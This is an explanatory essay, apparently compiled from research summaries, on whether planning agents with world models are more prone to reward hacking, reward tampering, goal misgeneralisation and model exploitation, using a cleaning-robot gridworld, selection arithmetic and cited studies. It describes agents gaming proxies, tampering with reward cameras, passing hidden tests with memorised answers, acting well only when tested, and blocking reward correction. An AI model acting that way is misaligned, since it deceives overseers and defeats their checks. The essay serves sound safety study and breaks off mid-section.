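# Are agents that plan with an internal simulator more prone to reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation?

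## What planning with an internal simulator is, and which failures are in question

Some artificial agents choose their actions by *planning*. Before acting, they predict the results of several courses of action, then take the one with the best predicted result. To make these predictions they use a *world model*, a component that predicts what will happen next given the current situation and a possible action. Engineers build planning into game-playing programs, robots and self-driving cars. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea in AI to a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

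The survey also notes that "world model" has a narrow and a wide use. In *reinforcement learning*, the branch of AI in which agents learn from a numerical reward, a world model is often just two learned functions, one that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and one that predicts the reward. Elsewhere the term covers general-purpose simulators, sometimes including video generators that no agent plans with. The narrow sense is the one relevant to how an agent chooses actions.

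This foresight is useful, but it may also be a hazard. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, claims that agents with world models are more capable of reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation "precisely because they can simulate the consequences of their own actions". This claim conflates several kinds of planning and several kinds of failure, which we need to separate before we can test it against evidence.

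### One decision, made two ways

Take a cleaning robot in a room of nine squares.

| Large stain (+10) | empty | empty |
|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | empty | empty |
| Robot | empty | Small stain (+5) |

Each turn the robot can move one square up, down, left or right. If it tries to move into a wall or the cupboard, it stays where it is. It cleans a stain by driving onto it, and its battery lasts four moves.

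Researchers call a toy environment like this a *gridworld*. Its *state* is everything that affects what happens next, namely the robot's position, the remaining stains and the battery level. The *actions* are the four moves. The *transition model* is the rule that gives the next state for each state and action, and the robot's world model approximates the room's true rule. The *reward* is a number the robot receives after each action, here 10 for the large stain, 5 for the small one and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule for picking an action in every state.

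One more piece is *discounting*, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the robot's total, or *return*, is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The cupboard blocks the direct way to the large stain, so the robot needs all four moves to get there. With γ = 0.9, that stain is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 from the starting square, and the small stain, two moves away, is worth 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, so the robot should go for the large one. With γ = 0.5 and the same rewards, the stains are worth 1.25 and 2.5, so it should go for the small one. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that count in the choice, which is ten for γ = 0.9 and two for γ = 0.5.

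Now suppose the robot is *model-free*. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes such agents as using their experience mainly to improve estimates of value. The robot has driven around this room thousands of times, and whenever a move led to reward, training slightly raised the number for that move in that state. For the starting square, the number is now about 7.29 for "right" and 4.05 for each of the other moves, which waste a turn against an obstacle and leave only enough battery for the small stain. To decide, the robot looks up the four numbers and chooses the move with the largest. Nothing in the lookup concerns stains or cupboards. If someone moves the cupboard, the numbers stay out of date until new experience corrects them.

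A planner arrives at the same move by comparing whole sequences of moves. With four moves to make and four choices for each, there are 4⁴ = 256 sequences. The planner rolls each one out in its world model, which predicts the square after the first move, uses that prediction as the starting point for the second, and so on. It scores each rollout by adding up the discounted rewards. The sixteen sequences that begin "right, right" score 4.5. Only "right, up, up, left" reaches the large stain, and it scores 7.29. The planner makes only the first move of that sequence, then checks its actual position and plans again, with three moves left and 64 sequences to compare. If a wheel has slipped, the new plan starts from the robot's actual position instead of the predicted one. Engineers call this loop *model-predictive control*.

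Comparing every sequence is practical only in toy problems, because at twenty moves there are over a trillion sequences. Practical planners sample some of them or use *tree search*, which extends the promising sequences and neglects the rest. Many also stop each rollout early and estimate the remaining reward with a learned *value function*.

Both robots go right. The model-free robot had to learn the value of that route by driving it, or at least its parts. The planner needed a world model that was correct about single moves, which it could use to put together a route it had never driven. If the designers raise the small stain's reward to 20 and tell the planner, it will go there the next time it plans. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, count this among the safety advantages of planning, because the agent can adjust its choices to a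 changed reward without new interaction with the environment.

### Planning in the moment and planning in training

An agent can use a world model heavily and still do no planning when it acts. Alver and Precup distinguish *decision-time planning* from *background planning*. In decision-time planning, the agent computes one action for its current state and usually discards the intermediate estimates. In background planning, simulated experience improves a stored value function that the agent later consults. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues give model-predictive control as the classic case of decision-time planning. Their classic case of background planning is Dyna, which trains an ordinary model-free learner on data generated by the model.

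The Dreamer family of agents belongs with Dyna. *Dream-MPC* (2026) sets out the training cycle. The algorithm draws stretches of recorded experience and fits the world model to them. From each recorded state it then imagines a trajectory some fixed number of steps long, with the model predicting the rewards and the value function estimating what lies beyond. It adjusts the policy so that the imagined returns go up, and adjusts the value function to match them. When a standard Dreamer agent acts, the policy answers directly. A cleaning robot built this way would practise all night in an imaginary room and run on habit during the day. (*Dream-MPC* itself adds planning at decision time to such an agent, so the two styles combine readily enough.)

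This matters for Parmar's claim. A Dreamer-type agent simulates the consequences of its actions during training, but when it acts, it looks much like the robot with the lookup table. Classing it as model-free would still be a mistake, because any behaviour that earned high reward in simulation can end up in its policy.

MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari games without access to their rules, uses planning both to choose actions and to train its network. An encoder turns past observations into a hidden state. For any action, the world model predicts a reward and the next hidden state, and another network suggests promising actions and estimates the value of the position. A tree search uses all of these to run a fixed number of simulations (150 per move on a small Go board in the experiments of Hamrick and colleagues, 50 in most of their other tasks), and MuZero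 picks its action according to how often the search visited each option. Training then moves the network's suggestions closer to the search's results, so that the next search starts from better guesses. MuZero's world model is an unusual simulator because it is trained to predict only rewards, values and policies, not the next observation.

Hamrick and colleagues switched parts of this search on and off across eight tasks, on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100. The median score was 46.7 when the agent looked ahead only one step in learning and chose actions without search. It was 90.3 when the agent used full search throughout training but none at test time, so most of the benefit of planning was already in the trained policy. Only two of the tasks, the control problem Acrobot and Go on a small board, gained much from search at test time.

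The experiment measured performance and not misbehaviour, so any lesson for safety is an inference. Still, it suggests that turning off the search at deployment need not undo what an agent learned through planning, good or bad. It also means that "planners" and "non-planners" are poor experimental categories unless researchers specify when each agent planned.

### Four failures

Designers have an *intended objective*, and they write a *proxy reward* to score the agent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments, separates the two by giving each environment a reward function that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. The cleaning robot can fail its designers in at least four ways.

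*Reward hacking*, also known as specification gaming, means scoring well on the proxy reward through behaviour that fails the intended objective. Suppose the designers reward the robot with 10 points for each act of cleaning and give it a larger battery. If it can tip its dirt back onto the floor, it can earn points all day by cleaning the same square. Similarly, in the Boat Race environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the designers want the boat to complete laps, but the reward counts crossings of certain tiles, so the boat can collect points by moving back and forth over one tile without completing a lap.

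*Reward tampering* means raising reward by altering the process that computes it or the information that process receives. For example, a robot rewarded when a ceiling camera shows a clean floor could cover the lens with a picture of one. Leike and colleagues note that an agent could also tamper with the human feedback behind a learned reward, the code that computes the reward, or the memory location that stores it. Their example is Super Mario World, which lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score.

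Usage varies. Leike and colleagues apply "reward hacking" to both of these failures and call the narrower one "reward gaming". They separate the two because each needs a different fix. A more accurate reward would stop the robot from recycling its dirt but wouldn't solve the problem of the covered lens, which calls for better protection of the hardware and software behind the reward.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Suppose the reward is exactly right, but the large stain was in the top-left corner of every training room. "Clean the stain" and "get to the top-left corner" then earn the same reward, so training does not favour one over the other. If the stain is later somewhere else, a robot that learned the second goal drives smoothly to an empty corner, much as agents trained on the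 video game CoinRun ran past a relocated coin to the end of the level. A robot that merely gets lost in an unfamiliar room does not count, because it is not competently pursuing a goal. In a planner, the wrong goal can be in the learned reward predictor or the value function, since these score the plans.

*Model exploitation* is choosing behaviour that does well in the agent's world model but badly in the real environment. Suppose the world model omits the cupboard. The model predicts that "up, up" will reach the large stain in two moves, for a return of 9, compared with 7.29 for the true route, so the robot drives into the cupboard. Replanning won't help unless the collision also corrects the model, because "up" will still look best.

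Planners systematically favour plans that their world model is too optimistic about. These plans rise to the top of the ranking, whereas the planner passes over plans the model is too pessimistic about, and little happens. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that, for robots near obstacles they cannot see, optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats model exploitation as a formal counterpart of reward hacking in which the transition model is flawed rather than the reward.

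| Failure | Where the fault lies | Reward actually received | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The reward as written | High | Spills dirt and cleans it again |
| Reward tampering | The reward process, once altered | High | Covers the camera |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The goal the agent learned | Low once the situation changes | Drives to an empty corner |
| Model exploitation | The world model | Low, though the prediction was high | Drives into the cupboard |

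Reward hacking and model exploitation are harder to tell apart when the reward model is learned. Exploiting that model's errors is reward hacking if the model scores the agent, and model exploitation if the agent only uses it to predict a reward that comes from elsewhere.

Any test of the claim also needs to treat model exploitation separately. An agent without a world model cannot exploit one, so planners are more prone to this failure by definition, and a planner that drives into a cupboard because its model is wrong is not evidence that planners hack rewards. A better world model may even reduce model exploitation while increasing reward hacking, because it contains fewer false shortcuts but predicts more reliably which real loopholes will earn reward.

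### What "more prone" could mean

That leaves the comparison itself. "Planners are more prone to these failures" can be a claim about reach, about choice or about damage.

The claim about reach is that planners can find exploits that other agents would miss, whether or not they go on to use them. This is the most natural reading of Parmar's phrase "more capable". In the nine-square room, one sequence of moves in 256 reaches the large stain. A robot choosing moves at random would find it about once in 256 tries, whereas a planner with an accurate world model finds it before its first try. The same would be true if the sequence led to a loophole instead of a stain.

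The claim about choice is that a planner takes an exploit more often than an equally capable agent that doesn't plan, when both can reach it. This is much harder to test, because planning tends to raise capability. Leike and colleagues list the planning horizon and the number of tree-search rollouts among the settings that can raise or limit an agent's performance. They expect higher performance to make surprising unintended behaviour more likely, but add that it could also help an agent avoid unsafe states. So if an agent that searches deeply hacks more than one that searches a little, the cause may be skill that a model-free agent could have gained through longer training.

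Foresight can also lead an agent to avoid an exploit. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes an environment in the gridworld suite with an item that gives 5 points of visible reward and then randomises 90 per cent of the agent's later actions. An agent drawn by the immediate 5 points takes the item. A planner whose world model includes the loss of control can take that loss into account and may well leave the item alone. Similarly, a planner might foresee that it could cover the camera but choose not to, because its current reward function gives that future no value.

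The claim about damage concerns what happens after an agent has learned a wrong goal. Suppose two robots have both learned to head for the top-left corner, and someone rearranges the furniture. The model-free robot may get stuck against a bookcase, while the planner finds a way round it and reaches the corner. If reaching the corner is harmful, the planner does more harm, even if planners learn wrong goals no more often than other agents do. How much more depends on how well planning carries over to new situations. When Hamrick and colleagues moved MuZero agents to unfamiliar mazes, search with the learned world model improved their scores only slightly, and beyond about 125 simulations per move it made them worse.

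## How search over untried plans can find flaws in a reward

Parmar's paper is a broad survey of what can go wrong with world models, from poisoned training data to operators who trust a simulation too much. Only a few paragraphs cover reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. In them, Parmar mostly argues that an agent with an accurate world model can predict how the proxy reward will respond to behaviour it has never tried. The agent can therefore look for shortcuts in simulation and act only once it has found one.

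Parmar also describes a route to goal misgeneralisation. The world model may learn to predict reward from things that merely accompany it in training, such as the lighting or the presence of a person. The agent then plans towards those things even where they no longer go with reward. (The same passage covers deceptive alignment, in which an agent behaves well only while it predicts that someone is testing it.)

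To illustrate reward hacking, Parmar imagines a robot that handles objects and trains inside its world model. The network's *reward head*, which predicts reward, estimates how likely the robot is to have completed its task. One motion makes the reward head predict success even though the robot has completed nothing, so the robot keeps repeating that motion. Its supervisors may not notice, because the simulated futures look coherent.

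Parmar calls this "reward hacking via world model exploitation", but it is reward hacking only if the reward head scores the robot, and model exploitation otherwise.

The paper's experiments are about sabotage. Parmar disturbed the first observation given to a small recurrent network with random weights, then measured how far the disturbance carried into its later states. After one step, the error was 2.26 times as large as in a network without memory. The ratio was 0.65 in a second architecture and about 0.03 in a debugging copy of DreamerV3. None of the experiments tests an agent with a flawed reward or compares a planner with an agent that doesn't plan. Parmar concedes that the claims about goal misgeneralisation and deceptive alignment "have not been directly demonstrated in frontier world models". The paper's case on reward hacking also rests on argument and citations.

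### A plan that nobody has tried

In an easier version of the cleaning robot example, the designers recognise a properly cleaned room whenever they see one, but they can't watch the robot all day. They rate a few thousand video clips and train a reward model to imitate their ratings. The robot has no hidden goal and does whatever it predicts the reward model will score highest. Whenever it does something new, the designers rate that too and update the reward model. One might expect these updates to fix any flaw in the reward quickly.

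That is a fair expectation if the robot learns by trial and error, because such a robot usually develops strange behaviour gradually. For example, it bumps its dirt tray, spills a little, earns a few points for cleaning up the spill, and then bumps the tray more often. The designers can rate the behaviour at each stage, so they have a decent chance of correcting the reward before the habit is fully formed.

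A planner can skip the stages. The reward model learned from rooms like those in the clips, but a room can be in vastly more states than that, and the training data did little to determine its scores for most of them. Some may well score higher than a clean room. Image classifiers have the same weakness. When researchers adjust an image to maximise a classifier's confidence that it shows a dog, they get a doggish texture that no person would take for a photograph of a dog. A planner whose world model covers the strange states of the room can look ahead to them, compare them with a clean room, and choose one. Because it has not acted on the plan before, the designers have had nothing to rate, and they first see evidence of the flaw when the robot carries out the finished exploit.

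This hardly matters if the exploit is spilling dirt, because the designers give the clip a terrible rating and the updated reward model no longer favours spilling. A planner may even drop the behaviour sooner than a model-free robot would, since it can respond to a changed reward without relearning its habits. The argument is strong only when the first execution does irreversible damage, or when the plan includes stopping the designers from correcting the reward. The section on agents that foresee changes to their own reward covers whether a planner would have any reason to stop them.

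An agent can do this without planning at the moment it acts. A Dreamer-type agent could learn an exploit in simulation and use it on its first day in a real room. Its designers would also have no plan to inspect before the robot moves, which they could have with a decision-time planner.

It is much less clear how often this would happen in practice. Reward models may become good enough to prevent it as they grow more capable, but this would be demanding because a planner may search everything its world model can represent, whereas ordinary adversarial examples are small changes to familiar inputs. The highest-scoring outcome might also be a bit odd but still good, such as an unnecessarily polished floor from a reward model that slightly overrates shine. Agents that don't plan exploit learned rewards too, so the argument supports at most a difference of degree between them and planners.

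The worry seems reasonable for a capable planner with a learned reward. But it's unclear from the argument whether a planner would reach the reward's flaws, or how bad the chosen plan would be if it did. Simple arithmetic helps answer both questions.

### Finding a ten-step exploit

Nearly every proxy reward has some exploit in principle, by a theorem explained in the next section, so the practical risk depends on whether an agent can reach it. Suppose an exploit requires ten specific actions in a row, with four options at each step, and every other sequence earns nothing. A robot that explores at random would need 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 tries on average to hit the exploit, which takes about twelve days at one try per second.

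A planner can simulate the same million sequences in its world model without spilling anything or being seen. It can find the exploit this way only if the world model gets all ten transitions right and the planner also predicts the payoff at the end. If the model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole chain right about 60 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per step, that falls to about 11 per cent.

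A planner can find an exploit it has never tried if its world model has learned each step from ordinary experience. In the case of spilled dirt, the robot has seen that tipping the tray drops dirt on the floor and that cleaning dirt earns 10 points. The planner can combine the two even if the robot has never done one after the other. But a world model trained on ordinary play of Super Mario World would contain nothing about the exploit that lets a player run arbitrary code, so the planner would predict no benefit from the necessary button presses. A model-free agent could still find that exploit by accident, since it doesn't need to predict what the buttons do. Planners therefore gain most from exploits that combine familiar steps in an unfamiliar order, and they can be worse than blind exploration at finding a real bug that their world model leaves out.

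The comparison with random exploration also overstates the planner's advantage, because model-free agents explore at random mostly at the start and then build on whatever has earned reward. If each correct action in the ten-step exploit earned a visible bonus, an agent could find the steps one at a time in at most 4 × 10 = 40 tries. The exploit in the Boat Race gridworld is like this, because the agent earns reward the very next time it crosses a tile.

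Practical planners do not check a million sequences either. A search with 150 simulations, the most that Hamrick and colleagues gave MuZero in their main experiments, covers about 0.014 per cent of the ten-step sequences. It would find the exploit only if its learned suggestions and value estimates guided it there, which is unlikely because they were trained on ordinary behaviour that never reached the payoff. A planner's advantage in finding exploits is therefore largest when they take many steps, give reward only at the end, and are close enough to normal behaviour for a guided search to find them.

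### Choosing the best of many plans

Now suppose the planner has no trouble generating plans, and there is no single hidden exploit. Every plan's score is slightly off, some too high and some too low. Write the score as

S = V + E,

where V is the plan's true value and E is the error. Let V and E be independent, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner compares N plans and carries out the one with the highest score.

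The error averages zero across all plans, but it tends to be positive for the chosen plan, because a high error makes a plan more likely to be chosen. Since the true value V and the error E have the same spread, we should expect them to contribute equally to any given score. If m(N) is the expected largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution, the winning score is √2 × m(N) on average, and half of that is error.

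| Plans compared | Expected score of the winner | Its true value | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The highest-scoring plan has an expected error of about 1.8 standard deviations among a hundred plans, and about 3.4 among a million. A designer who took the score at face value would greatly overestimate the plan's value. But the plan's true value rises as much as its error, so the designer should still prefer the planner that compared a million plans. This remains true with a noisier score, although error then makes up more of the winning score. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the highest-scoring of a million plans has an expected error of about 13.8 and an expected true value of about 1.5, which is still better than the average for a plan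 picked at random.

Under these assumptions, searching harder improves the outcome even though it makes the score less reliable. If search does no good, or does harm, at least one of the assumptions must be false.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the result of selecting plans for high scores depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens very quickly. For example, if true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, a score of 7 is about 200,000 times as likely to come from a true value of 3.5 and an error of 3.5 as from a true value of 0 and an error of 7. Plans with very high scores therefore tend to have both a high true value and a large error in their favour.

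*Heavy-tailed* errors are those whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. To score at least 100, a plan with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 100, which has a chance of one in a million. A plan with a true value of 3 needs an error of at least 97, which has a chance of about 1.1 in a million, but only about one plan in 740 is that good. A higher true value therefore barely improves a plan's chance of reaching the top scores, and most of the top-ranked plans are ordinary ones with enormous errors.

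Kwa and colleagues prove two results about a planner that accepts any plan scoring above a threshold. Raising the threshold works much like choosing the best of a larger number of plans. If the errors in the score are independent of true value, and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the expected true value of the accepted plans falls back to the average of all plans as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the accepted plans grows without bound instead.

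The term "catastrophic Goodhart" slightly overstates the theorem. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) In the limit, the planner does only as well as if it had picked a plan at random. How bad that is depends on where the plans come from. A random plan from a well-trained policy may be decent, whereas a random string of motor commands is useless at best.

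To check whether real reward errors are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for language models on 30,000 random strings each, and one of them also on 16,000 responses from a chat model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, though one set of random strings gave an ambiguous result. The researchers could observe only the total rewards, not the errors, and their samples covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so they may have missed the extremes. They add that many real-world quantities, such as financial returns, are heavy-tailed, so future rewards might be too.

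Independence is probably the less realistic assumption. In one of their examples, errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of true value, but only plans whose true value is within one standard deviation of the average have any error, so excellent plans are scored accurately. The very highest scores then go to mediocre plans, because only their scores can be inflated by error, and the true value of the chosen plan stops improving however hard the planner searches. Something like this seems plausible for the cleaning robot. The designers have rated many clips of normal cleaning, so the reward model's largest errors are likely to be on strange behaviour, which is also what the bad plans involve.

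Language models provide the clearest measurements of this kind of selection. In the *best-of-N* method, a model writes N answers to a prompt, and the one that a reward model scores highest is chosen. The method uses no world model, but a planner also ends by choosing the highest-scoring candidate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As selection against the proxy became stronger, the gold reward rose at first, then levelled off or fell. It would not fall if the proxy's errors were light-tailed and independent of an answer's quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality.

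Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, choosing among as many as 8,192 answers per prompt. They varied the feedback used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and for each proxy they looked for the number of answers at which gold reward peaked. The height of the peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since 500 times as much feedback raises √(ln M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

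Their theory gives a reason. Let σ be the spread of true value across answers and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Let K be the strength of selection, which for best-of-N is about ln N − 1 when N is large. The expected gain over an average answer is then at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Comparing more answers can help while K is the smaller of the two terms. Beyond that point, the bound depends only on the feedback, and further selection mostly finds the proxy's mistakes. The simplified model treats answers as unrelated, so feedback on some gives no information about the rest, and choosing an answer outside the feedback is the same as picking at random. Real reward models generalise from what people have rated, so a planner that searches untried plans usually has some information about them. But the further it goes from anything in the feedback, the closer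 it comes to picking at random.

For search to cause a catastrophe, the top-scoring plans would have to be much worse than average, and nothing so far shows that they are. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set out conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe but a sufficiently capable optimiser of a fixed objective produces a catastrophe. They also find that limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results, which fits the rise and fall in the language-model experiments. However, their variable is capability in general, so the argument would also cover a model-free agent that optimised the same objective just as well.

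### More capable agents and longer searches

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), was an early systematic test of whether capability leads to reward hacking. They built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments, in which agents controlled cars in traffic, set social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a diabetic patient, or played the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network. As further checks, they varied training time in Riverraid, the precision of actions in traffic, and the amount of infection testing available to the agent in the COVID simulation.

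In five of the nine cases, more capable agents ended up with less true reward. In four of those, the fall was abrupt, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. One case involved cars merging onto a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the agents stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged, so the many cars already on the motorway could keep going at full speed. This raised the average speed, but the stopped cars never finished their journeys. Extrapolating from the smaller agents would not have predicted this change.

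Greater capability didn't always hurt. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored more on both. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without firing a shot.)

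Pan and colleagues trained their agents with the model-free algorithms PPO, SAC and IMPALA, so planning was not among the capabilities they varied. The car on the slip road learned its behaviour without simulating the motorway, which shows that planning is not necessary for reward hacking, even the kind that appears suddenly. The experiment also supports comparing planners only with equally capable model-free agents.

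A direct test would keep the same world model and flawed reward, vary only how far ahead the planner looks or how many plans it compares, and measure how well the chosen plans do on both the flawed reward and the intended objective. Most studies that vary a world-model planner's search measure success at the task and don't use a deliberately flawed reward.

Hamrick and colleagues varied the depth of the search tree and the number of simulations in training. The effect of depth differed between environments, and too many simulations in training weakened the policy the agent learned from its search. But the agents' reward was also the researchers' measure of success, so a drop in performance can't be reward hacking as defined here.

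More recent work on robot planning gives mixed evidence. *Push-T* is a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a single plan succeeded in 12.5 per cent of Push-T episodes with a small search and 67.4 per cent with a larger one, although both searches scored plans in the same way. Success should have fallen if the larger search had mainly uncovered errors in the score. After the larger search, using the score to make the final choice made little difference, so most of the benefit came from the search itself rather than from taking the highest-scoring plan. But *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) includes three examples in which a planner succeeded with a reduced search and failed with the full one. These examples were hand-picked, so they can't establish how often this happens, and they don't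 show whether a flaw in the score was responsible.

The closest study to the missing test comes from programming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, each with a specification and visible tests. An outer loop repeatedly had the agent extend or repair a candidate program, then chose which candidate to continue from. The visible tests checked features one at a time and served as the proxy. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the specification required. *SpecBench* measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

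The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and for two of the three coding agents it grew in the later steps. The worst cases often became worse as the search continued. The effect of the search method varied by agent. One method, which is close to best-of-N, always kept the candidate with the best visible score so far. It produced the largest gap of the three methods with the agent Codex, but did better than a branching tree search with the agent OpenCode.

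The gap can overstate hacking. Some of it came from blatant cheating, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test answers, but an honest programmer who checked each feature separately could also leave bugs that appear only when the features interact. This may partly explain why stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, the reverse of what Pan and colleagues usually found. The search also differs from planning because the agents found their exploits by writing and running every candidate program and getting real test results after each attempt, whereas a planner with a world model would have had to predict those results.

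## How planners exploit errors in the simulator itself

Even with a perfect reward, the cleaning robot can choose a terrible plan if its world model is wrong about where the plan leads.

A robot plans its way out of a maze in which 30 walls each block a shorter route to the exit. Its world model has a 95 per cent chance of including each wall, independently of the others. The chance that it leaves out at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. A robot that moved at random in its simulator would rarely find the gap. A planner compares whole routes and takes the shortest, so if any walls are missing from the model, it plans to go through one of them.

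*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates the problem with a route that passes through a wall and reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the false route scores 0.81 and the real one 0.53, so the planner chooses the false route.

Learned world models tend to make mistakes where they had little training data. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained small maze models on 500 recorded moves each, and these predicted 84 to 88 per cent of moves correctly, depending on the size of the maze. A planner's scores for familiar routes are about right, so a route with a hugely inflated score probably passes through somewhere the model has hardly seen. Search selects high-scoring routes, so it steers the planner towards these errors, just as it steers towards strange states that a learned reward overrates.

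A wrong model can also cause an accident without the planner exploiting the error. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person along. The planner need not have preferred that route because of the error, and a car driving by habit, without planning, could have done the same.

### Two early experiments

Engineers have written about controllers exploiting faulty models since at least the 1990s, but the phrase "model exploitation" became common after two papers from 2018 and 2019.

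The earlier one is by Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained an agent on a scene from VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room. The agent's score was the number of time steps it stayed alive, up to 2,100 (about a minute), according to the longer version of their paper. The agent learned entirely inside its world model, which Ha and Schmidhuber called a dream.

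A setting called temperature controlled how random the dream was. At a very low temperature, the agent could get a perfect score in the dream, yet it did worse in the real game than a random policy. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that, in general, an agent easily finds behaviour that exploits errors in its world model, usually by visiting states far from the training data. But the low-temperature agent failed partly because the monsters in its dream failed to shoot whatever it did, so it could score perfectly without finding a clever exploit or learning to dodge.

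The later paper, *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), found much less exploitation. Janner, Fu and colleagues trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on short rollouts of predicted experience, and found that its returns in the world model were highly correlated with its returns in the real environment. They concluded that a policy may not exploit its model at all if the rollouts are short enough.

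A high correlation doesn't mean that the predictions were accurate. If a world model overrated every policy by exactly 100 points, the correlation would still be perfect, and a planner using that model would still choose the right policy because the ranking would be unchanged. A planner goes wrong when its model ranks policies in the wrong order, and the formal definitions of reward hacking and model exploitation are both about order.

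### Hackable rewards and exploitable models

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) defined reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts their definition to world models. J(π) denotes the expected return of a policy π.

| | Stays the same | Differs | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards R and R′ are *hackable* | The environment | The reward function | For some policies π and π′, R gives π the higher J, and R′ gives π′ the higher J |
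| Transition models T and T′ are *exploitable* | The reward function | The transition model | For some policies π and π′, T gives π the higher J, and T′ gives π′ the higher J |

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owners value each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward is 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic therefore gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owners would rather have those two rooms clean, so the pair of true and proxy rewards is hackable.

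In the nine-square room, "up, up" and the route round the cupboard are an exploitable pair, because the world model that omits the cupboard ranks "up, up" higher and the room's true transition model ranks it lower.

A better proxy for the three rooms, which gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, is still hackable if the robot can act at random. Without randomness, the proxy never ranks two choices of rooms in the opposite order to the owners. But if the robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, it earns 0.5 on average from the proxy, and its owners also value the result at 0.5. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it earns nothing from the proxy, but its owners value the result at 1. The proxy therefore ranks the coin toss above cleaning the kitchen, while the owners prefer the reverse.

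Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when the robot can choose among all policies, including random ones. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The result also holds for any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which means that it includes some policy along with every sufficiently small change to that policy's probabilities. This theorem is the basis for the earlier claim that nearly every proxy has some exploit in principle.

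The definition doesn't refer to how an agent chooses its policy, and Skalse and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about the path that optimisation takes. The attic proxy and the owners' true reward are hackable whether the robot plans or learns by trial and error, and even if nobody ever builds it. The theorem therefore can't support the claim that planners are more prone to reward hacking.

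### Why some policies end up in the wrong order

The proof for rewards doesn't apply to world models. It relies on a policy's value being linear in the reward, so that doubling every reward doubles the value. The value isn't linear in a transition model's probabilities, because the model is applied again at every step and the probabilities multiply. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* avoids this problem by looking at how the value changes when the policy changes.

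Think of a policy as a set of dials, each of which sets the probability of some action in some state. Consider just two of them:

| | Change in real value per unit | Change in predicted value per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Turn up dial x | +2 | +1 |
| Turn up dial y | +1 | +2 |

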